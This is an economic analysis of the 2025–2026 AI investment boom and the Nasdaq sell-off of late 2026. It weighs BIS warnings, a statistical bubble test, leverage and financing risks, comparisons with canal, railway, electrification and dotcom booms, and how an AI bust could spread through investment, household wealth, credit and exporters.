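The December issue also found that households and other small investors kept putting money into US share funds while institutions gradually took money out. The VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, reached a seven-month high.

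The BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (March 2026) described investors moving out of large US technology companies and into European and emerging-market shares, or into US banks, energy firms and smaller companies. The technology companies had reported strong earnings, but the hyperscalers' plans for even more capital spending made shareholders worry about future profits. Earlier in the boom, AI spending had tended to raise a company's market value. If it keeps lowering market value instead, managers will have one less reason to over-invest.

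The Magnificent Seven's P/E ratios had fallen by then, while the broader US market's were approaching dotcom-era levels. Investors who sold AI shares to buy the rest of the index would therefore not necessarily have avoided high valuations.

Individual shares had also become much more volatile than the index. If one company's shares rise by 10% and those of an equally large company fall by 10%, an index of the two doesn't move. Particular companies can therefore suffer large losses while the index stays calm, and these losses won't show up in the VIX, which measures only the index's expected volatility.

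Software companies suffered some of the worst losses, with their shares falling by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Shares in business development companies, which are listed funds that lend to private firms, fell by about 10%. The funds that had lent most to software companies did about five percentage points worse than the others. These shares fell because investors expected AI to work well, whereas Hernández de Cos worries that it will earn too little.

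### The test for explosive prices

Three BIS economists, Giulio Cornelli, Marco Lombardi and Andreas Schrimpf, asked in a box in the December issue whether US shares and gold were in a bubble. They applied a statistical test that uses only a price's movements over time. In its simplest form, the test models each price as a constant, plus ρ times the previous price, plus a random shock.

- If ρ is less than 1, the price tends to return to an average.
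- If ρ equals 1, the price is a random walk, and its level gives no help in predicting the next change.
- If ρ is greater than 1, the price is explosive, and increases tend to get larger as it rises. With ρ at 1.02 and no constant, the expected increase is 2 when the price is 100 and 4 when it is 200.

The test looks for evidence that ρ is greater than 1. Because nobody knows when a bubble began, researchers fix the sample's end date and repeat the test with earlier and earlier starting dates. If the strongest result passes a threshold that a random walk would rarely reach, they call the price explosive. Repeating this for every end date gives a history of explosive periods.

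The S&P 500 and gold had both passed the threshold in the preceding months. Each had done so before, gold around 1980 and US shares in the dotcom years, but not together in at least half a century. Nation Thailand's *BIS Issues First Alert in 50 Years Over Global ‘Double Bubble’ Risk* (2025) presented this finding as a first alert, but the box described the first time in that period that both prices had been explosive at once, not the BIS's first warning.

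The test's main weakness is that it ignores profits. If a company's earnings grow faster and faster, its share price can be explosive without anyone overpaying. Running the same test on the ratio of prices to earnings would help distinguish overpaying from earnings growth. The distinction matters for AI because the largest companies' profits had grown along with their share prices.

The economists wrote that the test "has reliably detected past bubbles", but a test can do that and still give many false alarms. They did find that high readings were typically followed by weak or negative returns, but that finding is based on only a few major booms.

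The result also doesn't show when a correction might come. The economists warned that one can take a long time to arrive and that investors who keep buying may still profit. Precious metals crashed within two months of the box's publication. Silver, which the box hadn't tested, fell by nearly 30% in one day in late January 2026, its worst daily loss since the 1980s, and gold also fell, though less sharply. But the Nasdaq was still setting records in October, ten months after publication.

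### Borrowed money in the share market

When the BIS gave its assessment in September 2026, other authorities were concerned about leverage, which is the use of borrowed money, or contracts with a similar effect, to make a larger investment. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote about growing leverage in bond and equity markets in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August (FSB, 2026). He was worried about how it interacted with high valuations and market concentration. Vamvakidis and Wu found that investors were using leverage to buy AI shares.

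The silver crash is a recent example of how leverage can worsen a fall in prices. In the March issue, BIS economists attributed part of the crash to leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise investors a multiple of an asset's daily return. Suppose such a fund has 100 of investors' money and promises twice the return on silver, so it holds contracts on 200 of silver. If silver falls by 30% in a day, the fund loses 60. It then has 40 left and contracts on 140 of silver. It should hold only 80, twice its remaining money, so it must sell 60 while the price is already collapsing.

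Investors who borrow to buy shares can face the same pressure. If the price falls, the lender may demand more collateral, and borrowers without spare cash then have to sell. The US share market is far larger than the silver market, so moving it as sharply would take much more forced selling. But when many leveraged investors own the same few companies, they will probably have to sell the same shares at the same time.

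Circular financing can make the earnings forecasts behind share prices fragile too. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If one of those companies got into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts would fall, along with the value of their stakes in the company.

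Professional investors disagreed about what would happen next. Pictet's *Barometer September 2026* (2026) predicted that shares would continue to rise strongly in the coming months because company earnings were growing solidly. In July, Jones's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk* had reported that the rating agency Fitch considered an AI market correction one of two dominant short-term risks to credit. By late September, higher interest rates, geopolitical uncertainty and growing doubts about AI were unsettling share markets, according to Ramser's *Marktkommentar 4. Quartal 2026* (2026).

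Prices reflected this disagreement. *Marktbericht 3. Quartal 2026* (Stolte, 2026) reports that US and European shares rose and fell during the third quarter and ended it roughly where they had started. The rally had therefore lost some momentum before the Nasdaq's last record.

### Large share offerings and index funds

Companies sold large numbers of new shares in 2026. In June, SpaceX, which makes rockets and owns the AI lab xAI, raised $86 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO), and soon afterwards it started selling $25 billion of bonds. The chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz called this a sign that markets were entering a bubble, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Share prices were unsettled in the weeks after the IPO, but the offering may not have been the cause, because investors had also begun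 to expect higher US interest rates.

New shares put downward pressure on the prices of existing ones because some buyers sell other shares to raise the money. They also spread a company's profit across more shares. If the company in the earlier example had 100 shares and issued five more, its earnings per share would drop from 10 to about 9.5 until the new money began to generate profit.

The ECB devoted a special feature of its November *Financial Stability Review* to the risks of large IPOs, share issuance and passive investing. Passive funds copy an index instead of choosing shares. When a newly listed company joins the index, they have to buy its shares regardless of price. Unless they have new money to invest, they must sell a little of everything else they own.

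The size of these purchases depends on how the index weights companies. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares but has sold only 50 to the public, and passive funds own 20% of the index. If the index counted all 1,000 shares, the funds would need 200, four times as many as the public holds. Most large indices avoid this by counting only shares that are available to trade, so the funds would need 10.

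Demand and supply change again when restrictions on sales by founders and early investors expire. If these owners sell another 250, passive funds need to buy 50, and other investors have to buy the remaining 200. The price a company reaches soon after listing, when few of its shares are available, may therefore be a poor guide to what investors would pay for the whole company.

Passive funds, which are sometimes blamed for making expensive shares more expensive, direct new savings towards the largest companies. But they don't need to buy more of a company when its price rises, because the shares they already own rise in value too. The Magnificent Seven make up 35% of the S&P 500, so about 35% of the money savers put into a fund tracking the index goes into those companies' shares, and the fund has to sell the same shares to raise about 35% of any money savers withdraw.

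Even an $86 billion offering is small next to the US stock market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars. A long series of offerings would be harder for investors to absorb, and Anthropic and some hyperscalers were planning to sell new shares that autumn.

### The fall in share prices from October to December

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index had closed at about 25,730 the day before, already some 7% below its October record of roughly 27,600, so more than half of the total decline came before the worst day.

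Chipmakers' shares fell much further. The PHLX semiconductor index, which tracks them, fell by more than 10% in October and again in November, losing a quarter of its value in total, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Shares fell again on 4 December, leaving the Nasdaq at 24,187, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). A month after its worst day, the index was only 0.5% lower than on 5 November but still between 12% and 13% below its record.

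### Why shares fell

In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the sell-off to investors' worries about how companies would finance AI, what returns the spending would bring, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Financing and returns are central to Hernández de Cos's argument, but he did not mention opposition to building data centres.

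If an election slowed data-centre construction, chipmakers and developers would lose sales, but owners of existing data centres could charge more for scarce computing power. The slowdown would also reduce over-investment. A resulting fall in share prices would not show that AI had disappointed its customers.

Interest rates are another possible cause. Some US policymakers had discussed raising rates by half a percentage point in December, according to minutes covered in Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The article appeared two weeks after the November plunge, so this news can't explain the fall, but investors had expected higher rates since the summer.

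The size of the fall doesn't show which cause mattered most. In the example at the start of this section, investors could have caused a 12% drop in the share price either by cutting their growth forecast from 20% a year to about 17% or by raising the discount rate by about three quarters of a percentage point. The much larger fall in chip shares suggests that worries about AI played a part, because higher interest rates affect all companies. But chip shares usually move more than the wider market, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

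News reports are also weak evidence of why a market fell, because journalists have to explain the fall within hours and usually choose from the worries that investors are already discussing. Investors had the same worries in October, when the Nasdaq reached its record. To show that doubts about returns caused the fall, an analyst would need evidence that investors lowered their earnings forecasts in those weeks, and that the shares with the largest forecast cuts fell the most.

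### Whether the fall proved the BIS right

The BIS called the rally vulnerable in September, and share prices fell sharply within two months. This fits its assessment, but a fall of 12% is not rare in a technology index. The BIS had also expressed concern about high share prices in every market review since September 2025, and a warning repeated often enough will eventually come shortly before a fall. In September 2025, the main reasons for concern were public debt and trade.

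It would also be unfair to judge the BIS only on timing. It warns central banks and supervisors so that they can check whether banks and funds could survive a fall, which is useful even if the fall comes a year later or never.

Hernández de Cos's argument in Mumbai ran from disappointing returns to damage to the wider economy, and the sell-off tested only part of it. Revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was still growing fast in the quarter before the November fall. AI revenue had not collapsed, but shareholders had become less willing to pay for future growth.

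Lenders had not withdrawn either. By late November, the month was already the second-busiest of 2026 for new AI-related debt, according to 金融界. Borrowing on that scale would have been very difficult if the fall in share prices had already started a wider financing crisis.

The evidence on capex is less informative. Alphabet and Amazon announced before 5 November that they planned to spend more in 2027, so their plans can't show how managers responded to the fall. Chip orders and the hyperscalers' next capex forecasts will be better evidence, because a company can keep paying for data centres already under construction long after it has decided to build fewer new ones.

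## Canals, railways, electrification and the dotcom boom

Hernández de Cos supported his warning with four historical booms that he said had each ended in a correction with "economy-wide implications". The BIS annual report called these corrections recessions, but they ranged from one of the mildest in modern American history to the worst of the twentieth century. An average of the four would therefore be a poor guide to an AI bust.

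### American canals in the 1830s

Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* makes clear that the BIS means the American canal boom, not the British one of the 1790s. The Erie Canal opened in 1825 and connected New York to the Great Lakes. It cost about $7 million, according to *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*. New York State paid for it, and the tolls were so profitable that other states borrowed to build their own canals, selling many of the bonds in London.

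In 1837 credit tightened on both sides of the Atlantic, cotton prices fell, and American banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. Borrowing recovered briefly before a second crisis in 1839. By 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted, although several had borrowed to set up banks, not to dig canals. Prices fell steeply, but estimates of output for this period are too rough to show whether it fell or by how much.

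### British railways in the 1840s

British railway investors bought shares in instalments, typically paying about a tenth of the price at the start and the rest as construction went on. Someone who put down £100 might have to pay another £900 later. In 1845 Parliament authorised around 3,000 miles of track, roughly as much as in the previous 15 years, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. At the peak, railway investment was 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the country.

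Then harvests failed, and Britain had to pay for imported grain in gold. The Bank of England raised interest rates while railway companies were still demanding instalments from their shareholders. Several banks and many trading houses failed in the crisis of October 1847, and the government let the Bank exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Share prices fell by two thirds, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026).

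Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but investment kept rising until 1847, when it reached £44 million, according to The Property Chronicle. Companies were still building lines they had planned before prices fell. The hyperscalers' spending could lag behind the sell-off of autumn 2026 in the same way.

In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s could have seen from trustworthy figures available at the time that demand would be too low. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters still bought shares. The mania was a disaster for investors, but Odlyzko also points out that it gave Britain a very useful national rail network.

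### Electrification and the slump of the 1930s

Only 12% of American homes had electricity in 1916, more than three decades after New York's first central power station opened, but 63% had it by 1927, according to *很多人想简单了，未来可能经历多次AI泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Electrification is the least convincing of the four precedents. The chart in the BIS report labels it "Roaring 20s", but Americans also invested heavily in cars, roads and houses in that decade. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), puts US investment in electrification at an average of 1.1% of GDP, but that figure covers 1905 to 1925, before the years the BIS has in mind.

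That figure still allows a rough estimate of how much of the slump electrification could explain. If power investment was 1.1% of GDP in 1929 and then stopped completely, and each dollar of lost investment reduced other spending by two dollars, output would have fallen by 3.3%. US output actually fell by about 26% between 1929 and 1933, so even under these extreme assumptions, the lost investment would explain only about an eighth of the slump. Most economic historians give far more weight to the failure of about 9,000 banks, the shrinking money supply, and the gold standard, which discouraged central banks from cutting interest rates. The Huxiu article also attributes the 1929 crash to borrowing and speculation, not to the technology.

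The way power companies raised money is more relevant to AI. Many belonged to holding companies, which belonged to other holding companies, and each layer borrowed. Suppose a power company has assets of 100 and debts of 60. A holding company owns all its shares, worth 40, and has borrowed 24 to buy them. A second holding company owns all the shares of the first, worth 16, and has borrowed 10, which leaves 6 for its own shareholders. If the power company's assets lose 6% of their value, those shareholders lose everything, although the power company itself is still sound. Samuel Insull's utility empire, which had many such layers, collapsed in 1932.

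### The dotcom and telecoms boom

Two booms overlapped in the late 1990s. Internet start-ups raised money mainly by selling shares, while telecoms companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable. Publicly traded US telecoms companies increased their annual capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report* (2026).

Telecoms companies were preparing for internet traffic that didn't come. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a figure that people later traced to WorldCom, one of those companies. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. It was actually doubling about once a year, so it would grow only eightfold in that time. The World Bank blames the crash on over-optimistic forecasts rather than on the technology, which worked.

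When the industry crashed in 2002, only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. Telecoms firms had debts of about $1 trillion, and 23 of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in US history. The Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and US business investment fell by roughly 9% in two years. Yet the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, the economy grew by about 1% over the year, and few banks failed.

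### Equipment makers that lent to their customers

Telecoms equipment makers added to the boom by lending customers money to buy their products, a practice known as vendor finance. Lucent, one of the largest American manufacturers, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that sold wireless broadband to businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost money on the loans and lost a customer, as a chipmaker would if an AI lab it had backed collapsed.

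Lucent's loans to its customers are the closest historical parallel to today's circular deals, but chipmakers and cloud companies mostly buy shares instead. Suppose a supplier puts 100 into a customer whose business turns out to be worth 60. If the money was a loan, the customer can't repay it in full and may go bankrupt. If the supplier bought shares, they lose 40% of their value and the customer carries on. Shares therefore make bankruptcy less likely. But if the customer does go bankrupt, a lender usually recovers something, while a shareholder usually gets nothing.

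The labs' spending commitments, such as Anthropic's $895 billion, also work rather like debt. A supplier's stake in a lab doesn't reduce them, so a lab with no loans could still run out of money, as Winstar did.

The AI suppliers are in a better position in one respect. Much of Winstar's industry was selling capacity that hardly anyone used, and some telecoms companies sold network capacity to each other so that both could report revenue. In late 2026, by contrast, cloud companies couldn't meet demand. AI labs use the chips they buy, although their investors pay for some of that use.

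### The four booms and AI compared

The table compares the four booms with the AI boom. Most of the figures for output and banks reflect other problems in those years as well as the end of the investment boom.

| | US canals, 1830s | British railways, 1840s | US electrification, 1920s | US dotcom and telecoms, 1990s | AI, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | No comparable figure | 7% in the peak year | 1.1% on average in 1905–25, no comparable figure for the late 1920s | 0.8% on average in 1996–2003 (telecoms only) | About 2% in 2026 (US hyperscalers) |
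| Main sources of money | State bonds | Shares paid for in instalments | Bonds and shares, often through holding companies | Shares, bonds and supplier loans | Earnings, bonds, private credit and leases |
| What ended the boom | Tighter credit, falling cotton prices | Failed harvests, higher interest rates | Stock market crash, bank failures | Higher interest rates, too little traffic | Still under way |
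| Fall in share prices | Not comparable, as states owned most canals | About two thirds | 89% (Dow Jones, all industries) | 78% (Nasdaq) | 12–13% (Nasdaq) |
| Fall in investment | No comparable figure | More than half by 1850 | More than 80% (all private investment) | About 9% (all business investment) | None yet |
| Output | Estimates too rough | Estimates too rough | Fell 26% | Grew about 1% in 2001 | Still growing |
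| Banks | Widespread failures | Several failures | About 9,000 failures | Few failures | No crisis |

The railway figure of 7% in the first row is for the peak year, while the electrification and telecoms figures, both from Van Nieuwerburgh, are averages over many years, which makes the railway boom look larger by comparison. The telecoms figure also leaves out computers and software. With those included, US investment in IT reached nearly 5% of GDP in 2000. Aldasoro and colleagues found that total IT investment had passed that peak by mid-2025, but data centres and IT factories, their measure of the AI boom, made up only about a fifth of that total.

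Opinions on the size of the AI boom changed quickly. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues thought the rise in AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, had reached a similar view from data for early 2025. By July, *The AI investment race* ranked the boom among the largest technology investment booms in US history.

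Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US investment in AI data centres and their power supply will average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, up from 2.8% in a March draft. That is a larger share than went to American canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms. However, the comparison is between planned spending on AI and actual spending in the earlier cases. Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s would also look larger if measured by its plans, because promoters proposed 9,500 miles of railway and abandoned many of the lines.

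The BIS chart shows investment as a multiple of its level just before each boom, rather than as a share of GDP. This makes the timing of the booms easy to compare but hides their size. An industry that grows from 0.1% of GDP to 0.4% has the same multiple as one that grows from 1.75% to 7%, though the smaller industry's collapse would do far less damage.

### Why the recession of 2001 was mild

Booms that ran on borrowed money have often ended worse than the dotcom boom did. The clearest example involving a new technology is the American railway boom after the Civil War, which Hernández de Cos left out. Ahamed (2026), who has written a history of the boom, puts its scale at 2–3% of GDP. According to the World Bank, railway companies relied heavily on bonds, and when a financial crisis in Europe made investors there sell their bonds, the market couldn't absorb them all. Jay Cooke's bank, a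 leading seller of railway bonds, failed in 1873. More than a hundred railway companies went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to Tiarsmith's *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (2026).

Whether a boom is financed with shares or debt does not by itself determine how badly it ends. Telecoms companies had borrowed about $1 trillion, and the recession of 2001 was still mild. Their bondholders lost a great deal, but most of them didn't depend on depositors who could withdraw their money on demand. Low inflation also allowed the Federal Reserve to cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. In 1873, by contrast, Jay Cooke's bank did have depositors, and the United States had no central bank.

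The total amount of AI debt is less informative than who holds it and how those lenders fund themselves. An opinion piece in Arab News argues that AI losses would spread more easily than dotcom losses because banks and insurers are ultimately exposed to the bonds, leases and private credit involved. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is premature to say that AI poses the kind of systemic risk associated with past credit booms. The comparison with 2001 is reassuring about private credit funds that lock in their investors' money, but less so about the banks that lend to those funds. With central banks raising rates in the autumn of 2026 to contain inflation, rapid rate cuts like the Federal Reserve's in 2001 would be harder.

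### Whether the four examples are typical

Hernández de Cos chose four booms that ended badly, so these examples can't show how often booms end that way.

Some large booms have paid off. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, as wildly speculative but also profitable. Relative to the economy, it was as large as an investment of about $2 trillion would have been in the United States in 2010. Critics reasonably objected that its promoters were extrapolating from a couple of successful lines, but the promoters turned out to be right. By the mid-1840s, when the next and much worse mania was beginning, people regarded the earlier one as a success.

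A fairer test includes all booms, however they ended. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers about 200 booms that required large physical investment, drawn from a study of nearly 800 technologies. Three quarters ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Even this sample may overrepresent busts, because a boom is more likely to be recorded as one if it ends in a crash.

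A bust in one industry need not cause a recession. Warren and Gildea's examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s, whose collapse did little harm to the rest of the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues looked at the wider effects of six earlier investment booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s, both more than five times as large relative to GDP as the AI boom was in mid-2025. Economic growth slowed by just over one percentage point on average after these booms ended. It slowed most after the dotcom boom, although that boom was comparatively small. These figures measure the change in growth, so a fast-growing economy can slow sharply and still have only a mild recession.

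With these broader samples, the historical case for expecting a bust in AI shares and investment remains fairly strong. The case for expecting a deep recession is much weaker, because it depends mainly on the 1930s, when the banking system failed.

### What an AI bust would leave behind

*AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) distinguishes booms that build something useful, such as railways, from those that don't. Trains still run on routes from the 1840s, and internet traffic eventually filled much of the fibre laid during the dotcom boom. Chips and other IT equipment, which account for most of the cost of a data centre, wear out or become obsolete within years. After a bust, new owners would therefore get less of lasting value than the buyers of bankrupt railways did. Lenders would also have less time to wait for prices to recover.

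But one advantage of short-lived equipment is that a glut ends sooner. Suppose an industry has built twice the capacity that customers want, and demand grows by 20% a year. If the equipment lasts for decades, demand takes almost four years to catch up. If a fifth of the original equipment goes out of service each year, capacity falls from 200 units to 120 in two years while demand rises from 100 to 144, so the glut ends during the second year. Telecoms companies faced a much longer wait. With 2.7% of their fibre in use, traffic had to grow 37-fold to fill it, which would take more than five years even if traffic doubled every year.

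Because chips age quickly, the forecast is therefore worse for investors and lenders, but the slump in investment looks likely to be shorter if demand for AI keeps growing. If demand stopped growing, companies would have no reason to replace their old chips.

### Whether today's investors are stronger

Unlike most railway promoters and internet start-ups, the hyperscalers have other, very profitable businesses to support them, and their AI customers already pay. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now operating, whereas earlier industries that went bust had built ahead of paying customers. This is the best reason to think that AI is different, and it makes a wave of failures like the telecoms bankruptcies unlikely among the largest firms.

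The companies' profitability is a better reason to expect them to survive than to expect their investment to continue. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. A profitable company that misses this target can cut its capital spending and survive, but the smaller borrowers that depend on its orders may not.

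## How an AI bust would spread through the economy

Shareholders of AI companies would be the first to lose money in a bust. For the whole economy to suffer, as Hernández de Cos fears, the losses would have to reach people and companies that have little to do with AI. They could spread through investment, household wealth, credit, foreign investors' US shares, and the exports of countries that make AI hardware.

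### Falling investment

AI investment added roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025, according to estimates cited in *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report. But investment adds to growth only when it rises. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and its AI investment rises from 1 to 2, which adds a point to growth. If investment stays at 2 the next year, it adds nothing, and if it returns to 1, it subtracts a point. Hyperscalers could therefore slow the economy by holding their capex steady.

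Imports would reduce the damage to the US economy. US hyperscalers' capex is about 2% of GDP. If they cut it by a third and half of the cancelled equipment would have come from abroad, US output would fall directly by about 0.3%, and foreign suppliers would lose the same amount in sales.

The BIS is particularly worried about the contractors that design and build data centres, because their finances are comparatively weak. Suppose a contractor has revenue of 100, costs of 75 that vary with its workload, and fixed costs of 20, such as rent and interest. It makes a profit of 5. If it loses a fifth of its orders, revenue falls to 80 and variable costs to 60, but fixed costs stay at 20, so it makes no profit. Any larger cut causes a loss, while the hyperscaler that cancelled the orders has more cash than before.

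Dearer credit could also delay or end planned construction if earnings disappoint, the OECD warned in December, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Household wealth

When share prices fall, households cut their spending by a fraction of the wealth they lose. Economists' estimates of that fraction mostly range from 2 to 5 cents a year for each dollar. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, for example, estimated 3.2 cents in 2021 by comparing US counties. US households' shares are worth roughly twice their yearly income, according to a chart in the BIS report.

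The table shows the yearly cut in spending for households with an income of 100 and shares worth 200.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending cut at 2 cents | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

US household income after tax is about three quarters of GDP, so a 20% fall in share prices would reduce spending by about 0.9% of GDP if households spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost. That alone wouldn't cause a recession, because the IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If share prices halved, the loss of spending would cancel out about a year's growth.

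These numbers support Hernández de Cos's claim that a correction could hurt more than earlier ones did. The ratio of share wealth to income has more than doubled since 2010, so the same percentage fall in share prices would have had less than half the effect then. Shares also made up more of US households' net worth at the end of 2025 than at the end of 1998, during the dotcom boom.

However, households usually adjust their spending over a year or two, so a brief fall does little harm. Many also haven't spent all their recent gains. In early December the Nasdaq was 12–13% below its record but still about 25% higher than at the end of 2024. Rich households own most shares and can lose a lot without changing how they live, which is one reason to doubt the highest estimates.

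Poorer households would suffer more from lost jobs than from lower share prices, and many have few savings. The OECD found that many households had drawn on their savings to keep spending during the energy shock, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

### Private credit funds, banks and insurers

Private credit funds often borrow from banks to add to their investors' money. Suppose a fund has 100 from investors and 50 from a bank, and has lent all 150 to companies. If an AI bust cuts the value of the company loans by 10%, they are worth 135. The fund still owes the bank 50, so the investors' stake falls to 85.

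Some investors then ask for 10 back. The fund has no spare cash, so it has to sell loans. Buyers might pay full value if the fund had time to wait, but in a crisis they offer only 80%. The fund therefore has to sell loans worth 12.5 to raise 10. The remaining investors bear the loss of 2.5, which gives everyone a reason to withdraw early.

Most private credit funds avoid this problem by locking in their investors' money, but funds for ordinary savers often allow regular withdrawals. The BIS reported that such funds already faced growing withdrawal requests in the first half of 2026. Some sold assets to repay investors even though their contracts didn't require them to.

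Direct lending funds, the largest type of private credit fund, have quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If a third of those loans became worthless, the funds would lose 5% of their portfolios. Software companies often borrow from several funds at once, so one company's failure can hurt many lenders. But AI's success has hurt software companies, so they might become safer borrowers if AI disappointed. That would offset some of the losses on loans to AI companies.

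Chips are poor collateral for these loans. The OECD estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in leading AI chips has grown by 49% a year, according to Yicai. At that rate, the same performance that a $100 chip provides would cost $67 a year later and $45 after two years. A lender that advanced $70 against the chip needs the borrower to repay at least $25 within two years, or the collateral may no longer cover the loan. Shortages can keep the prices of old chips above these levels, but a bust would end the shortages.

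The bank in the example loses nothing unless the fund's loans lose two thirds of their value. It could still react to the first losses by lending less to the fund, which would then have to sell more loans or stop making new ones. The BIS is worried about this because private credit has become an important source of money for smaller companies, which create many jobs. A small manufacturer with no connection to AI could lose its loan because its lender had lost money on a data centre.

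Banks can also lose money directly if their collateral turns out to be worth less than they thought. The recent collapses of First Brands and Tricolor in the United States and Market Financial Solutions in Britain, none of them AI companies, left some big banks with large losses, as FT中文网 reported.

In the euro area, banks' exposure to non-banks reached about 11% of their total assets at the end of 2025, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Most of it is loans, mainly short-term and backed by collateral, and a substantial share goes to borrowers outside the euro area. Non-banks also provide short-term funding to banks and could withdraw it quickly if falling asset prices left them short of cash, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*. The ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board found that these vulnerabilities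 were concentrated in a few very large banks.

In May the ECB considered open-ended corporate bond funds especially vulnerable, because their investors can withdraw at short notice and the funds hold few assets they can sell easily. It did not consider private markets a systemic concern for the euro area, although stress could spread to the euro area from the United States. Pension funds and insurers have the largest private credit exposures in the euro area relative to their assets. Most of their savers can't withdraw suddenly, so these institutions have more time than a bond fund to absorb losses.

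### Foreign investors in US shares

US companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, according to the BIS. A European saver with €100 in a fund that tracks the index has about €64 in US shares, so a 20% fall in those shares would cost the saver about €13 even if every other market were unchanged.

A falling dollar could increase the loss. In past crises the dollar often rose, which partly protected foreigners who owned US assets. But in the IMF's most pessimistic AI scenario, the dollar weakens as share prices collapse, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). If the dollar also fell by 10%, the saver's US shares would be worth 46, and the loss would rise from 13 to 18.

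European spending might fall less than American spending, because European households own fewer shares relative to their incomes and often own them through pension funds, whose members may not notice a loss for years. Foreign investors would also bear some of the losses from a US crash, spreading them across more people. The ECB is concerned about more than shares, because European investors have also bought AI companies' bonds. Since so much of the investment depends on debt, a change in sentiment could carry losses beyond the stock market, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

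### Korea and other exporters of AI hardware

Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. The AI boom has hidden weak consumer spending in several Asian economies. Export income also helped them through the energy crisis, so losing it would hurt them more if energy prices were still high when AI investment fell.

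Hernández de Cos pointed out that five firms earned about 43% of Korea's export revenue in early 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. A 30% fall in those firms' export revenue would cut the country's total by 13%, compared with 8% two years earlier. The firms also sell products other than AI hardware, so an AI bust wouldn't affect all of their exports. Their customers are concentrated too. Kurtenbach reported that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

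Much of the increase in AI exports comes from higher prices, according to Hernández de Cos, and prices can fall faster than production. If Korean factories made the same number of chips and sold them for 30% less, most workers might keep their jobs and real GDP might barely change, but profits, bonuses and tax revenue would fall sharply. Countries that import chips for their data centres would gain from the lower prices.

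He also warned that windfall gains from these exports may contribute to domestic asset bubbles, but he named no country and did not explain how. One plausible route begins with bonuses, dividends and tax revenue from the chip industry. People use some of this money to buy homes and shares, prices rise, and banks lend more because their customers' collateral is worth more. When chip revenue falls, borrowers' incomes and the value of their homes can fall together. A local bank could then lose money in an AI bust even if it had not lent to any AI company. To confirm this, economists would need to find that household debt and house prices grow unusually fast in the places that benefit most from AI exports.

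### The BIS's comparison with 2008

The strongest warning in the BIS's annual report concerns credit. The BIS compared a sudden repricing of risk, whether set off by an AI bust or higher interest rates, with the global financial crisis of 2008 and the market panic of March 2020, and said it could be "similarly disruptive". The warning applies only if share prices fall sharply, investors reassess the risk of lending to companies in general, and companies find it very hard to borrow. The BIS noted that share and credit markets rarely fall sharply at the same time.

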